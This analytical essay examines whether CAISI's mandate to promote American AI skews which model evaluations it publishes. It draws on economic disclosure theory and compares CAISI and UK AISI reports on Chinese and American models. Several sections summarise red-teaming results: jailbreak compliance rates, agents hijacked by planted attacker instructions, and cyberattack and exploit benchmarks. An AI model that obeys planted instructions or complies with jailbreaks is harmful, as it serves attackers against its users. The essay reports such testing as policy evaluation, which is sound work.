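If a tester publishes results immediately, every developer that puts its risk above 25% declines testing. Giving developers notice and time to make repairs before publishing raises that limit to 50%. A voluntary tester that insists on immediate publication will therefore tend to see the models most likely to pass and miss the ones that most need testing. This is the best argument for some limits on publication, and it does not depend on leniency toward the industry.

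But delay only helps when the developer can fix the problem that testers found. OpenAI could close two security holes in a day, but it could not do much in a day about a model that was good at designing pathogens, so advance notice would hardly reduce the harm to OpenAI from that report. A developer in that position would want the testers to say nothing, and if they agreed, they would get access but the public would learn nothing from it.

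The government can also make refusal worse for the developer. If refusing meant losing 2 units, say in government contracts, the developer with a 30% risk would accept immediate publication, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. Araujo and colleagues thought a similar threat had probably already made it easier for government institutes to negotiate access, since companies risked stronger enforcement if they did not cooperate. Companies may therefore grant access as much from fear of regulation as from goodwill.

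Testers can gain access by accepting limits on publication, but the example does not show that they need a promotion mandate. A tester could offer every developer the same notice and time for repairs without being told to promote American AI.

### Whether partnership needs a promotional mission

Critics can accept nearly all of the argument above and still object that partnership is different from promotion. Araujo and colleagues noted that companies want a tester to protect their trade secrets and spare them duplicate paperwork. An office can do both without opposing foreign regulation.

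The dates support the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which, according to NIST, already planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before Lutnick issued the new mandate, so it had given government testers access to at least some of its unreleased safeguards while the American office still had "safety" in its name. The renamed office, CAISI, later tested ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI described that work as an extension of a partnership more than a year old.

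Defenders can reply that companies rely on a tester's friendly mission to predict how it will behave. A developer can't know in advance what a tester will do with a damaging result, and the agreements are not legally binding, but the mission gives the developer some idea of what the tester's superiors will reward. An office ordered to be industry's main point of contact seems unlikely to surprise a company with public criticism, and if a Secretary deleted those orders, companies might take the deletion as a warning.

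The day after Lutnick's announcement, BSA (2025) welcomed the new office and said that making it the main industry contact "encourages focused collaboration". But a trade association can easily issue a welcoming press release, and this one does not show that any company shared more than it would have otherwise. BSA praised the contact role and NIST's expertise but did not mention opposing foreign regulation or dominating international standards. If companies do rely on a signal from the mandate, the contact role, its mildest part, may be enough.

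The signal also reaches customers, so a mission that is too friendly to the industry can hurt developers by making good test results less valuable to them. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis of its systems "builds accountability and trust", which is part of what a developer gains from a test. That gain shrinks if customers discount a good result because the tester has orders to promote the industry. If it fell from 5 units to 2.5, the developer with a 30% risk would refuse the test even with notice and time to repair, because its expected loss would still be 3.

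Defenders make a stronger argument when they question what deleting the promotional duties would achieve. CAISI's staff would no longer have official instructions to favour American AI. But they would still need the consent of the companies whose models they test, so they would have the same practical incentive to stay on good terms with the five American developers that give them access.

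## Can readers correct for selective publication?

CAISI's orders to promote American AI are public, so a defender of the mandate can argue that readers will allow for it, much as they allow for a salesman's interest in a sale. The mandate might then reduce CAISI's credibility somewhat, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. Critics doubt that readers can correct for it this way. Economists have studied the same problem for decades, mostly for sellers and buyers, and their results support the defenders only under conditions that AI testing often doesn't meet.

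### When silence gives the finding away

The defenders' best case comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981). A seller has a box of apples. Buyers can see that it holds between 0 and 100, and they know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty. Being vague never gets the seller a better price, so the seller states the true number.

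Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman or a regulated firm that chooses which data to show. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the decision-maker should adopt "extreme skepticism" and the salesman or firm should disclose everything.

Suppose CAISI published its findings on nine American models, and everyone knew that it had also tested a tenth. Readers would assume the worst about the tenth. An official who wanted to protect the tenth model's developer would gain nothing by withholding the report, and would do better to publish it unless the finding was disastrous. The promotion mandate would not affect what readers believed.

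Grossman's argument requires that a seller's statements be true, that buyers can check them afterwards at no cost, and that buyers know the seller has the information. CAISI's published figures probably meet the first condition but often fail the second when the model is unreleased. The third condition is the least well met, because the mandate doesn't require CAISI to announce that it has tested a model.

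### What secrecy does

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), a later paper on company disclosures, gives the key insight: a manager who has information can pretend to have none, because investors don't know which managers have it. Investors then price a silent company at a weighted average:

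price after silence = (chance the manager is hiding something × average value of what managers hide) + (chance the manager knows nothing × average value of all companies)

A manager withholds any news that would bring a lower price than silence would. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the manager knows the value, the manager will hide any value below about 41. At 90% the cut-off falls to about 24, and at 99% to about 9. The manager hides less bad news as investors become surer that the manager knows the value, but still hides some unless they are certain.

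At CAISI the innocent explanation would be national security, the reason reportedly behind the June 2026 halt to publication. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of findings are adverse, and that security rules forbid publication of a share *s* of all findings, whatever they say. A neutral tester publishes everything else. A promotional tester publishes only the reassuring findings that the rules allow, so it is silent about every adverse finding and about a share *s* of the reassuring ones. After it says nothing, the chance that the finding was adverse is

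0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*s*).

When a neutral tester withholds a finding, the chance that it is adverse is always 30%, because the rules remove good and bad findings at the same rate. The table shows the promotional tester's results per 100 findings. The last column shows how many adverse findings a reader would not expect if they wrongly assumed the tester was neutral.

| Share unpublishable (*s*) | Findings not published | Chance that an unpublished finding is adverse | Adverse findings the trusting reader does not expect |
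|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 100% | 21 |
| 40% | 58 | 52% | 13 |
| 80% | 86 | 35% | 4 |
| 100% | 100 | 30% | 0 |

At 40% secrecy, for example, the trusting reader assumes that 30% of the 58 unpublished findings are adverse, or about 17, when the true number is 30. The bias misleads this reader most when secrecy is low. Under a total ban, the two testers behave identically because neither can publish anything, and the public learns nothing because of the ban rather than the bias.

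Low secrecy also makes the bias easier to detect. With no secrecy, a neutral tester would always publish, so readers could identify a promotional tester the first time it stayed silent. At 40% secrecy, readers could notice that a promotional tester's published findings were all reassuring. A neutral tester's first ten publications would all be reassuring only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). But readers could calculate this only if they knew that about 30% of findings are adverse, and nobody outside the testing bodies has a good estimate of the real figure.

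Readers lose information even if they know exactly how the promotional tester behaves. At 40% secrecy, a neutral tester would have published 18 adverse findings. The promotional tester withholds them, and readers cannot tell which of its 58 unpublished results they are. Readers can assign each of those 58 models a 52% chance of an adverse finding, which is right on average but too harsh on the 28 without one and too lenient on the 30 with one.

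Readers can also correct for bias that doesn't exist. If CAISI were neutral but readers took its mandate as proof of bias, they would expect about 21 adverse findings among the 40 cases where it published nothing, when there were only 12. The mandate would then hurt American developers even if no official had acted on it.

The example leaves out that security rules probably cover a larger share of adverse findings than reassuring ones, since a finding that a model can help build a weapon is an obvious candidate for classification. Suppose the rules cover 80% of adverse findings and 20% of reassuring ones. The chance that an unpublished finding is adverse is then 63% with a neutral tester and 68% with a promotional one. Readers should worry about silence from either tester, and they would have great difficulty telling the two apart.

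### Framing that readers can see through

Readers can know everything about a tester's bias and still act differently because of it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the result of an investigation honestly but may choose how to investigate. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

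A promotional tester instead aims to prevent action. Suppose that 60 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that customers take precautions only when danger is more likely than not. If the tester reports candidly, customers take precautions with those 60. Now suppose it labels each model "reassuring" or "alarming", and puts all 40 safe models and 40 of the 60 dangerous ones under "reassuring". Half of the models with that label are dangerous, so customers take no precautions with them. They take precautions only with the 20 dangerous models labeled "alarming".

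Customers in this example know the labelling rule and correctly think that a "reassuring" model has an even chance of being dangerous. They still can't undo the framing, because the label doesn't tell them which of these models are safe. The reports also leave them no better off. Without a tester, they would take precautions with all 100 models, 40 of them needlessly. With this tester, they fail to take precautions with 40 dangerous models, and customers who act at even odds consider those two mistakes equally bad.

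Kamenica and Gentzkow's real-world examples of such rules include schools' coarse grades and agencies' hospital scores. A testing body could similarly use a scale of two or three broad risk levels. The label would influence readers much less if the body also published the underlying scores, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, because a careful reader could ignore the label and use the scores.

The result also depends on the tester committing in advance to a labelling rule that readers know, and keeping to it. A tester that could change the rule afterwards would be tempted to call the last 20 models reassuring too. Readers would expect that, ignore the label and take precautions with all 100 models. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender never does better without commitment than with it, so no tester could get rational readers in this example to act on fewer than 20 models. They think commitment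 is a reasonable assumption where law or procedure holds the sender to a rule, as when medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. CAISI publishes methods for particular reports, but nothing in its mandate stops it from changing its scale between one report and the next.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies something closer to CAISI's position: an expert body whose superiors sometimes overrule it. In one example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and orders a report on the economy from the central bank. The bank either follows the announced method or gives in and publishes whatever the leader wants, and the firm cannot tell which happened. If the bank always follows the method, the leader does best with a fairly vague report, and the firm invests 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 2. If the bank follows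 it only two times in three, the vague report no longer persuades the firm to make its largest investment, so the leader has to order a fully revealing one. Average investment is then 1.33, and the firm is better off than before. If the bank follows the method any less often, even a fully revealing report doesn't help the leader, and investment falls to 1, the same as with no report.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 models. If officials overrule the testers no more than two-thirds of the time, customers may still skip precautions when a model is labeled "reassuring", but only if the testers apply a stricter rule to make up for the interference. If officials overrule them more often, customers ignore the label and take precautions with every model. The mandate's defenders can therefore fairly argue that a government that wants to promote its AI industry has a selfish reason to protect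 its testers' credibility. But the government has this reason only if readers have a good idea of how often officials interfere.

### Choosing which tests to show

Testers can also mislead by running many tests and reporting the best results. Suppose that a safe model passes any given test 80% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, and that a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the tester runs one test and reports a pass, the reader should think there is an 80% chance that the model is safe. If the tester runs ten tests and reports only one pass, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% the reader started with, because a safe model will almost certainly pass at least one of the ten and a dangerous one will do so 89% of the time.

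Readers can correct for selective publication only if they know how many tests the tester ran. Requiring CAISI to publish something about every model would not help much, because a tester with enough results could comply by publishing only flattering ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, similarly argue that laws requiring a fixed amount of disclosure have little effect when people have plenty of evidence to choose from, because those people rarely stay silent anyway. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selection, because selection is harder to detect than silence.

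### What people do in experiments

The theories above assume that readers reason correctly from what they know. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption with a game in which one player has information and chooses whether to reveal it to another. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on how they were doing. The players who withheld news predicted this accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold it.

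Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, built on that game. In their basic version, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is more accurate. In theory, as with Grossman's apples, senders should reveal every number above 1, so receivers should treat silence as a 1. In practice, senders revealed only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s, and 57.2% of all numbers. At those rates, more than three-quarters of the hidden numbers were 1s and 2s, and a sensible guess after silence would have been about 2. Receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if silence carried no information.

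In another version, the sender had two secret numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. Revealing only one gave the receiver an obvious hint that the other was low. Senders expected receivers to notice this and revealed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, but receivers did not become noticeably more suspicious. If readers of AI evaluations behave the same way, a report that covers cyberattacks but not biology will not make many of them worry about biology. But the experiment also suggests that a tester may publish more bad news because it expects readers to be suspicious, even if they aren't.

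Farina, Fréchette and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for choosing among test results. Senders could show receivers one or three pieces of evidence, and had exactly that many, 10 or 50 to choose from. Receivers knew how many pieces the sender had. They became more sceptical as that number grew, but remained too optimistic in every version. Their errors were about the same size whether senders hid evidence or picked the best of it. Picking did more damage overall because senders did it far more often.

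A minority of senders in that experiment behaved better than the theory predicts. They showed their best evidence when the truth was good, but withheld misleadingly good evidence when the truth was bad. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. CAISI's career scientists may well include many such people, but we can't tell from an experiment with ordinary subjects how those scientists would act under orders from a Secretary.

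Readers seem to do better in experiments on commitment and secrecy. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) found that people responded to a sender's commitment broadly as theory predicts. Farina and Leccese also describe two older experiments in which the sender might have had nothing to reveal, as in Dye's theory, and those results matched the theory too. So people may interpret silence reasonably well when a game makes explicit that the sender may have had nothing to reveal.

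Subjects in these games knew that the sender had something to disclose, what it might be, and what the sender wanted. Most readers of a CAISI report know less, so the experiments probably understate the public's errors. The experiments may overstate the errors of people who read such reports for a living. Feedback makes a large difference in the laboratory, but most readers of AI evaluations rarely get any because they seldom find out what a tester withheld.

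### Who can make the correction

Researchers who follow AI testing are best placed to correct for selective publication, because they may learn from a developer's system card or from colleagues that CAISI tested a model, and will notice when no report appears. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that, if a sender's rule for what to disclose stays the same, silence is stronger evidence of concealment when the sender is more likely to have had information. According to Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, companies withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the company has news. If CAISI had to publish a list of the models it had tested, even without results, more readers could notice a missing report and suspect concealment, so its officials would have less to gain from silence.

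A rival tester may be able to publish the findings that a promotional tester left out, which helps readers more than discounting the published results. Suppose CAISI is the promotional tester in the secrecy example, where 40% of findings can't be published, and a neutral British tester examines the same 100 models. CAISI publishes none of the 30 adverse findings, because secrecy rules block 12 and it chooses to withhold the other 18. If British security rules also block 40% of findings, but independently of the American rules, the number of adverse findings that neither office publishes falls to 12. The number is the same if both countries' rules block the same findings, which seems more likely for allies that share intelligence, because the British office then publishes the 18 that CAISI chose to withhold. The benefit disappears if the developer keeps the British testers out, as Anthropic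 did with Mythos 5.1.

Buyers are much less able to correct for selective publication. A hospital choosing an AI product probably doesn't know which models CAISI has tested, so it won't notice when a report is missing. It may see a press release or a line in the developer's marketing, but neither includes the underlying scores. The general public is in much the same position. Legislators have more power to find out, because they can summon officials and ask for briefings, but they can't ask for a finding unless they know it exists, and few have staff who could work out what a benchmark score leaves out.

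Specialists will sometimes warn everyone else. But a specialist who suspects that CAISI has withheld something about an unreleased American model can usually say only that there is no report. The developer can answer that security rules explain the missing report, and often neither the specialist nor the customer can check.

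## Does the published record favour American developers?

Outsiders can look for a pattern in what CAISI published, but they cannot see the findings it withheld. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI released five evaluation reports on particular models, all of them Chinese. American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The office's evaluation reports on American models date from late 2024, before the promotion mandate, when it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with UK AISI. NIST still lists both reports among the office's publications.

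| Published | Model (developer) | How the testers got it | Compared with | Main result | Wording of the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) and o1 (OpenAI), in separate reports | From the developer, before release | Other American models | Results of joint tests with UK AISI | Neutral |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Downloaded weights | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark, and much easier to misuse | "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" |
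| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Open weights | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at release, but behind on cyberattack and software tasks | Neutral |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Downloaded weights | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind, but cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests | Neutral |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Downloaded weights | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Probably the best open-weight model at release, with mixed safeguards | Neutral |
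| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), jointly with UK AISI | Hosted version, before the weights came out | Unnamed American models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind the leaders at cyberattack | "Preliminary Assessment" |

Only the September 2025 report has a verdict in its title, and only its NIST page quotes a politician. The four later pages are plainer. CAISI had the same mandate throughout, so any effect the mandate has on the wording is inconsistent.

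### What the first DeepSeek figures support

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. In December 2025 CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for most of the same models and added Kimi K2 Thinking. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

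| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyberattack) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyberattack) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
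| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on all eight tests, so the claim about performance is sound if the question is which country leads. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American model that anyone can download, on six of the eight and lost only on the cyberattack tests. It also beat Opus 4 on three, though by just half a point on GPQA. On performance alone, a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could have seen these figures as a reason to choose DeepSeek.

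The claim about cost depends much more on the choice of comparison. NIST's heading was that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence under it was that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini, the small version of GPT-5. The result is useful to a buyer free to choose any model, but it doesn't show that American models in general cost less. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* then broadened the claim, reporting that DeepSeek had higher operating costs than "leading U.S. models".

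The security results are much harder to attribute to framing. CAISI tested DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, which was the choice most favourable to the Chinese side. Under a common jailbreak, it still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, none of them can have complied with more than 32%.

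NIST also announced that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. It gave no underlying rates for this comparison, which could have been 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The announcement therefore shows that the R1-0528 agents were more vulnerable, but gives readers little idea of how often the attacks worked.

CAISI's propaganda test, which had a narrower purpose, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That result is useful to anyone deploying DeepSeek in, for example, a news product. But because the test was built from the Chinese government's talking points, it can't detect a slant towards those of another government.

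The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking shows smaller choices of emphasis. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, although its score on CVE-Bench was almost 14 points higher. Kimi also had the highest score of any model on SMT 2025, but CAISI left this result out of its key findings. That omission seems fair, because Kimi led GPT-5 by less than one problem out of 58. CAISI did say that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier.

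### The critics of the first report

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's September 2025 report a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models without built-in refusals and has a stake in open weights. He objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models or with older American ones, had not tested American models for American bias, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could run. He also said the report offered no evidence of backdoors or spying and blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and its downloadable weights, which don't.

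Some of Hartford's criticisms are mistaken. CAISI did include an open American model, gpt-oss, and none of the findings NIST announced was about backdoors. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI had run the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the security results describe the models Hartford was defending. Hartford is right about the one-sided bias test, and his complaint about open models is partly fair, because the announcement groups gpt-oss with closed products that have more layers of protection. If the announcement had given a separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss, readers could have seen how much of the gap came from DeepSeek and how much from openness.

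CAISI doesn't appear to have answered Hartford directly, but its next DeepSeek report explained its choices of benchmarks and price comparison in more detail.

### Eight months or two

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Both results can be accurate because they come from different tests.

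CAISI got from test scores to months with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of five subject areas equal weight. On its ability scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI calculated the lag in months by finding when the best American model had the ability V4 Pro has now.

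GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro on eight of the nine benchmarks in the report and tied on the ninth, so V4 Pro was clearly behind the best American model. The size of the lag is less secure. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, and came within a point on a fifth. It lost badly on three:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, by 14 points;
- PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, by 16;
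- the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, by 17.

DeepSeek had reported no scores on these three benchmarks. CAISI built the first two, and estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them. Each was one of at most two benchmarks used to test V4 Pro in its subject area, so the three probably affected the total considerably.

Relying on such tests is defensible, because developers can train on public problems, deliberately or not, and can leave their worst results out of a technical report. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that it was running the model properly. These steps rule out some ways of rigging a comparison, but they can't show that the chosen mix of subjects was the fairest, and no outsider can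 rerun PortBench to check.

The benchmark scores in the July report on GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. This counts against deliberate rigging, because an office looking for tests that made Chinese models look bad would have kept it.

### Which American model is the fair price rival

CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It included this in its key findings and wrote in a heading that V4 "costs less than other models of similar capability". CAISI's 2025 headline on price, published under the same mandate, was the opposite. The V4 result is good evidence that CAISI will publish a result that helps a Chinese competitor.

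The size of the advantage again depends on the comparison. CAISI dropped American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunks of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The cost filter removes the comparisons in which a cheap Chinese model would look best.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how much the choice of American model matters in a cost comparison. On the institute's shorter cyber tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's rule makes sense for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate American model, but someone already paying for Opus would learn more from the British figure.

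### A British check on the numbers

UK AISI has no orders to promote American AI, so its tests of the same models are a useful check on CAISI's. The two offices agree closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and UK AISI found the same on its shorter tasks. On long simulated attacks, UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with the slightly older Opus 4.5.

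The British results for V4 Pro were more mixed. The model was five months behind on the shorter tasks, but on the simulated attack it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not led the field even then. CAISI's figure of eight months is at the harsher end, but it covers mathematics, science and other subjects as well as cyberattack, so it doesn't contradict the British figures.

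The offices differ more in emphasis. UK AISI reported that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. CAISI stressed that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both statements are true. UK AISI wanted to tell defenders how long they had before dangerous abilities became freely available, whereas CAISI has orders to track an international competition.

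The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* went further and accused CAISI of depicting a widening gap where an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The Decoder also wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The first criticism fits CAISI's chart better than its text, which said that the American lead tended to be roughly eight months and did not claim that it was growing. But The Decoder's own headline suggests that many people took the chart to mean that China was falling behind.

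### Filters off, then on

CAISI's test set-up for GLM-5.2 gave the American models a subtler advantage. CAISI switched off their system-level safeguards, such as filters, when it measured what the models could do, and switched them back on when it measured how well the models resisted misuse. It ran the Chinese models without added filters in the misuse tests, because someone who downloads the weights gets none.

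Each decision is reasonable, because filters would hide a model's real abilities and a misuse test should reflect what users actually encounter. Together, though, the decisions give American models the higher ability score of an unfiltered model and the better safety score of a filtered one, a combination no customer can buy. Z.ai's own hosted service may also have protections that the test missed. CAISI warned that results from such services could differ, especially on safeguards.

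Other choices helped GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reported that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried ever worked on the model. Testers trying to make a rival look weak would probably not have made these choices. CAISI also disclosed the filter settings, so readers can allow for them.

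### American abilities as a lead or as a hazard

The same numbers can measure national success or danger. The main finding of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

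K3 scored 32.2% on the benchmark and the American group averaged 76.2%, a comfortable American lead if the results are read as a race. But the results also show that American models could turn about half of the browser flaws tested into the most serious kind of attack, at least with their filters off. A report on American models would probably have opened with that finding. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the two offices did not name the American models.

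The promotion mandate can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI endorsed the same wording and a report about K3 will naturally lead with K3. The offices also stated the limits of their work. They called it preliminary, based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark, and reported that K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

UK AISI, however, has published results for named American models. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 68.6%, and that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated company attack in two of ten attempts. CAISI has published scores for named American models only in reports on Chinese models. For example, Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score of 57.2% appears in the GLM-5.2 appendix, where readers may not think to look.

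### Why the reports are all about Chinese models

By May 2026 the office had published three reports as CAISI and two as the earlier institute. If each report counts as one evaluation, more than 35 of its 40-plus evaluations had produced no public report. NIST (2026) described where the other results go in slides for an advisory committee. The agreements with developers provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", and a task force of federal agencies passes findings to national security officials. The slides list the DeepSeek report under a separate line of work, "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models".

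A good part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Anyone may test an open-weight model and publish the results, and the best Chinese models have open weights while most of the best American ones don't, so even a neutral tester would publish more about Chinese models. This doesn't explain why there is no report on gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI had already tested for the DeepSeek comparison. A neutral office might have skipped gpt-oss because it was well behind the frontier, but CAISI published a report on DeepSeek V3.1, which was about as far behind.

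Chinese developers also publish less about safety, which makes an outside test of their models more valuable. Z.ai reported no results of its own on cyberattack, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, while American developers issue long system cards. Whatever its mandate, a small office might sensibly focus on the models the public knows least about.

American results may also contain company secrets, especially when the model is unreleased or the testers have seen how its filters work. Any tester with voluntary access would face this problem. But the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the British results on GPT-5.5 and Mythos, show that a testing body can publish some findings about American models without revealing secrets. The terms of access may have become stricter since 2024. The administration did not disclose the details of its 2026 agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate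 Upcoming Models*.

The other explanation is that the government asked for reports on China. The AI Action Plan ordered publication, "as appropriate", on Communist Party talking points and censorship, but gave no equivalent order for American models. This explanation is compatible with the distortion claim, because an instruction to publish the faults of foreign competitors, in a plan for winning a race against them, is an effect of a promotion mandate. Concern about foreign propaganda could justify part of the instruction, since a government with no industry to promote might also want citizens to know which chatbots repeat it.

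However, the reports went beyond the instruction, which covered propaganda and censorship but not price, programming ability or how many months China was behind. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek report, it said the plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, omitting the words "as appropriate" and the restriction to talking points. Since the plan did not ask for the capability comparisons, CAISI or its superiors must have chosen to publish them. By July 2026 the reports contained those comparisons but no longer included the propaganda results the plan had requested.

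There is also political demand for the comparisons. When Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, he praised it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Both CAISI evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek.

### What the system cards add

Some of CAISI's unpublished work on American models might appear in developers' own documents. But Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding flaws and credit CAISI with none.

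The published record is consistent with the mandate having made CAISI reluctant to examine American models closely. It is equally consistent with CAISI having found less because it has a fraction of the British budget, or having found flaws that the developers or security officials kept unpublished. CAISI already had its promotional orders when it found the flaws that OpenAI credited to it in 2025, which counts against the first explanation. The White House also removed a new director between that work and Transformer's article, which could weaken any office's testing, whatever its mandate. The system cards give reason to doubt how much CAISI contributes, but they can't identify the cause.

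### The comparison that would settle it

CAISI's published reports cover Chinese models and not American ones, and their framing sometimes makes the American lead look larger or more general than the data show. There is little support in the published record for the charge that CAISI produces false numbers about Chinese models, since British results broadly match CAISI's and CAISI has published findings favourable to Chinese developers. The record contains no evidence on whether CAISI has withheld unfavourable findings about American models, and more reports on Chinese models won't provide any.

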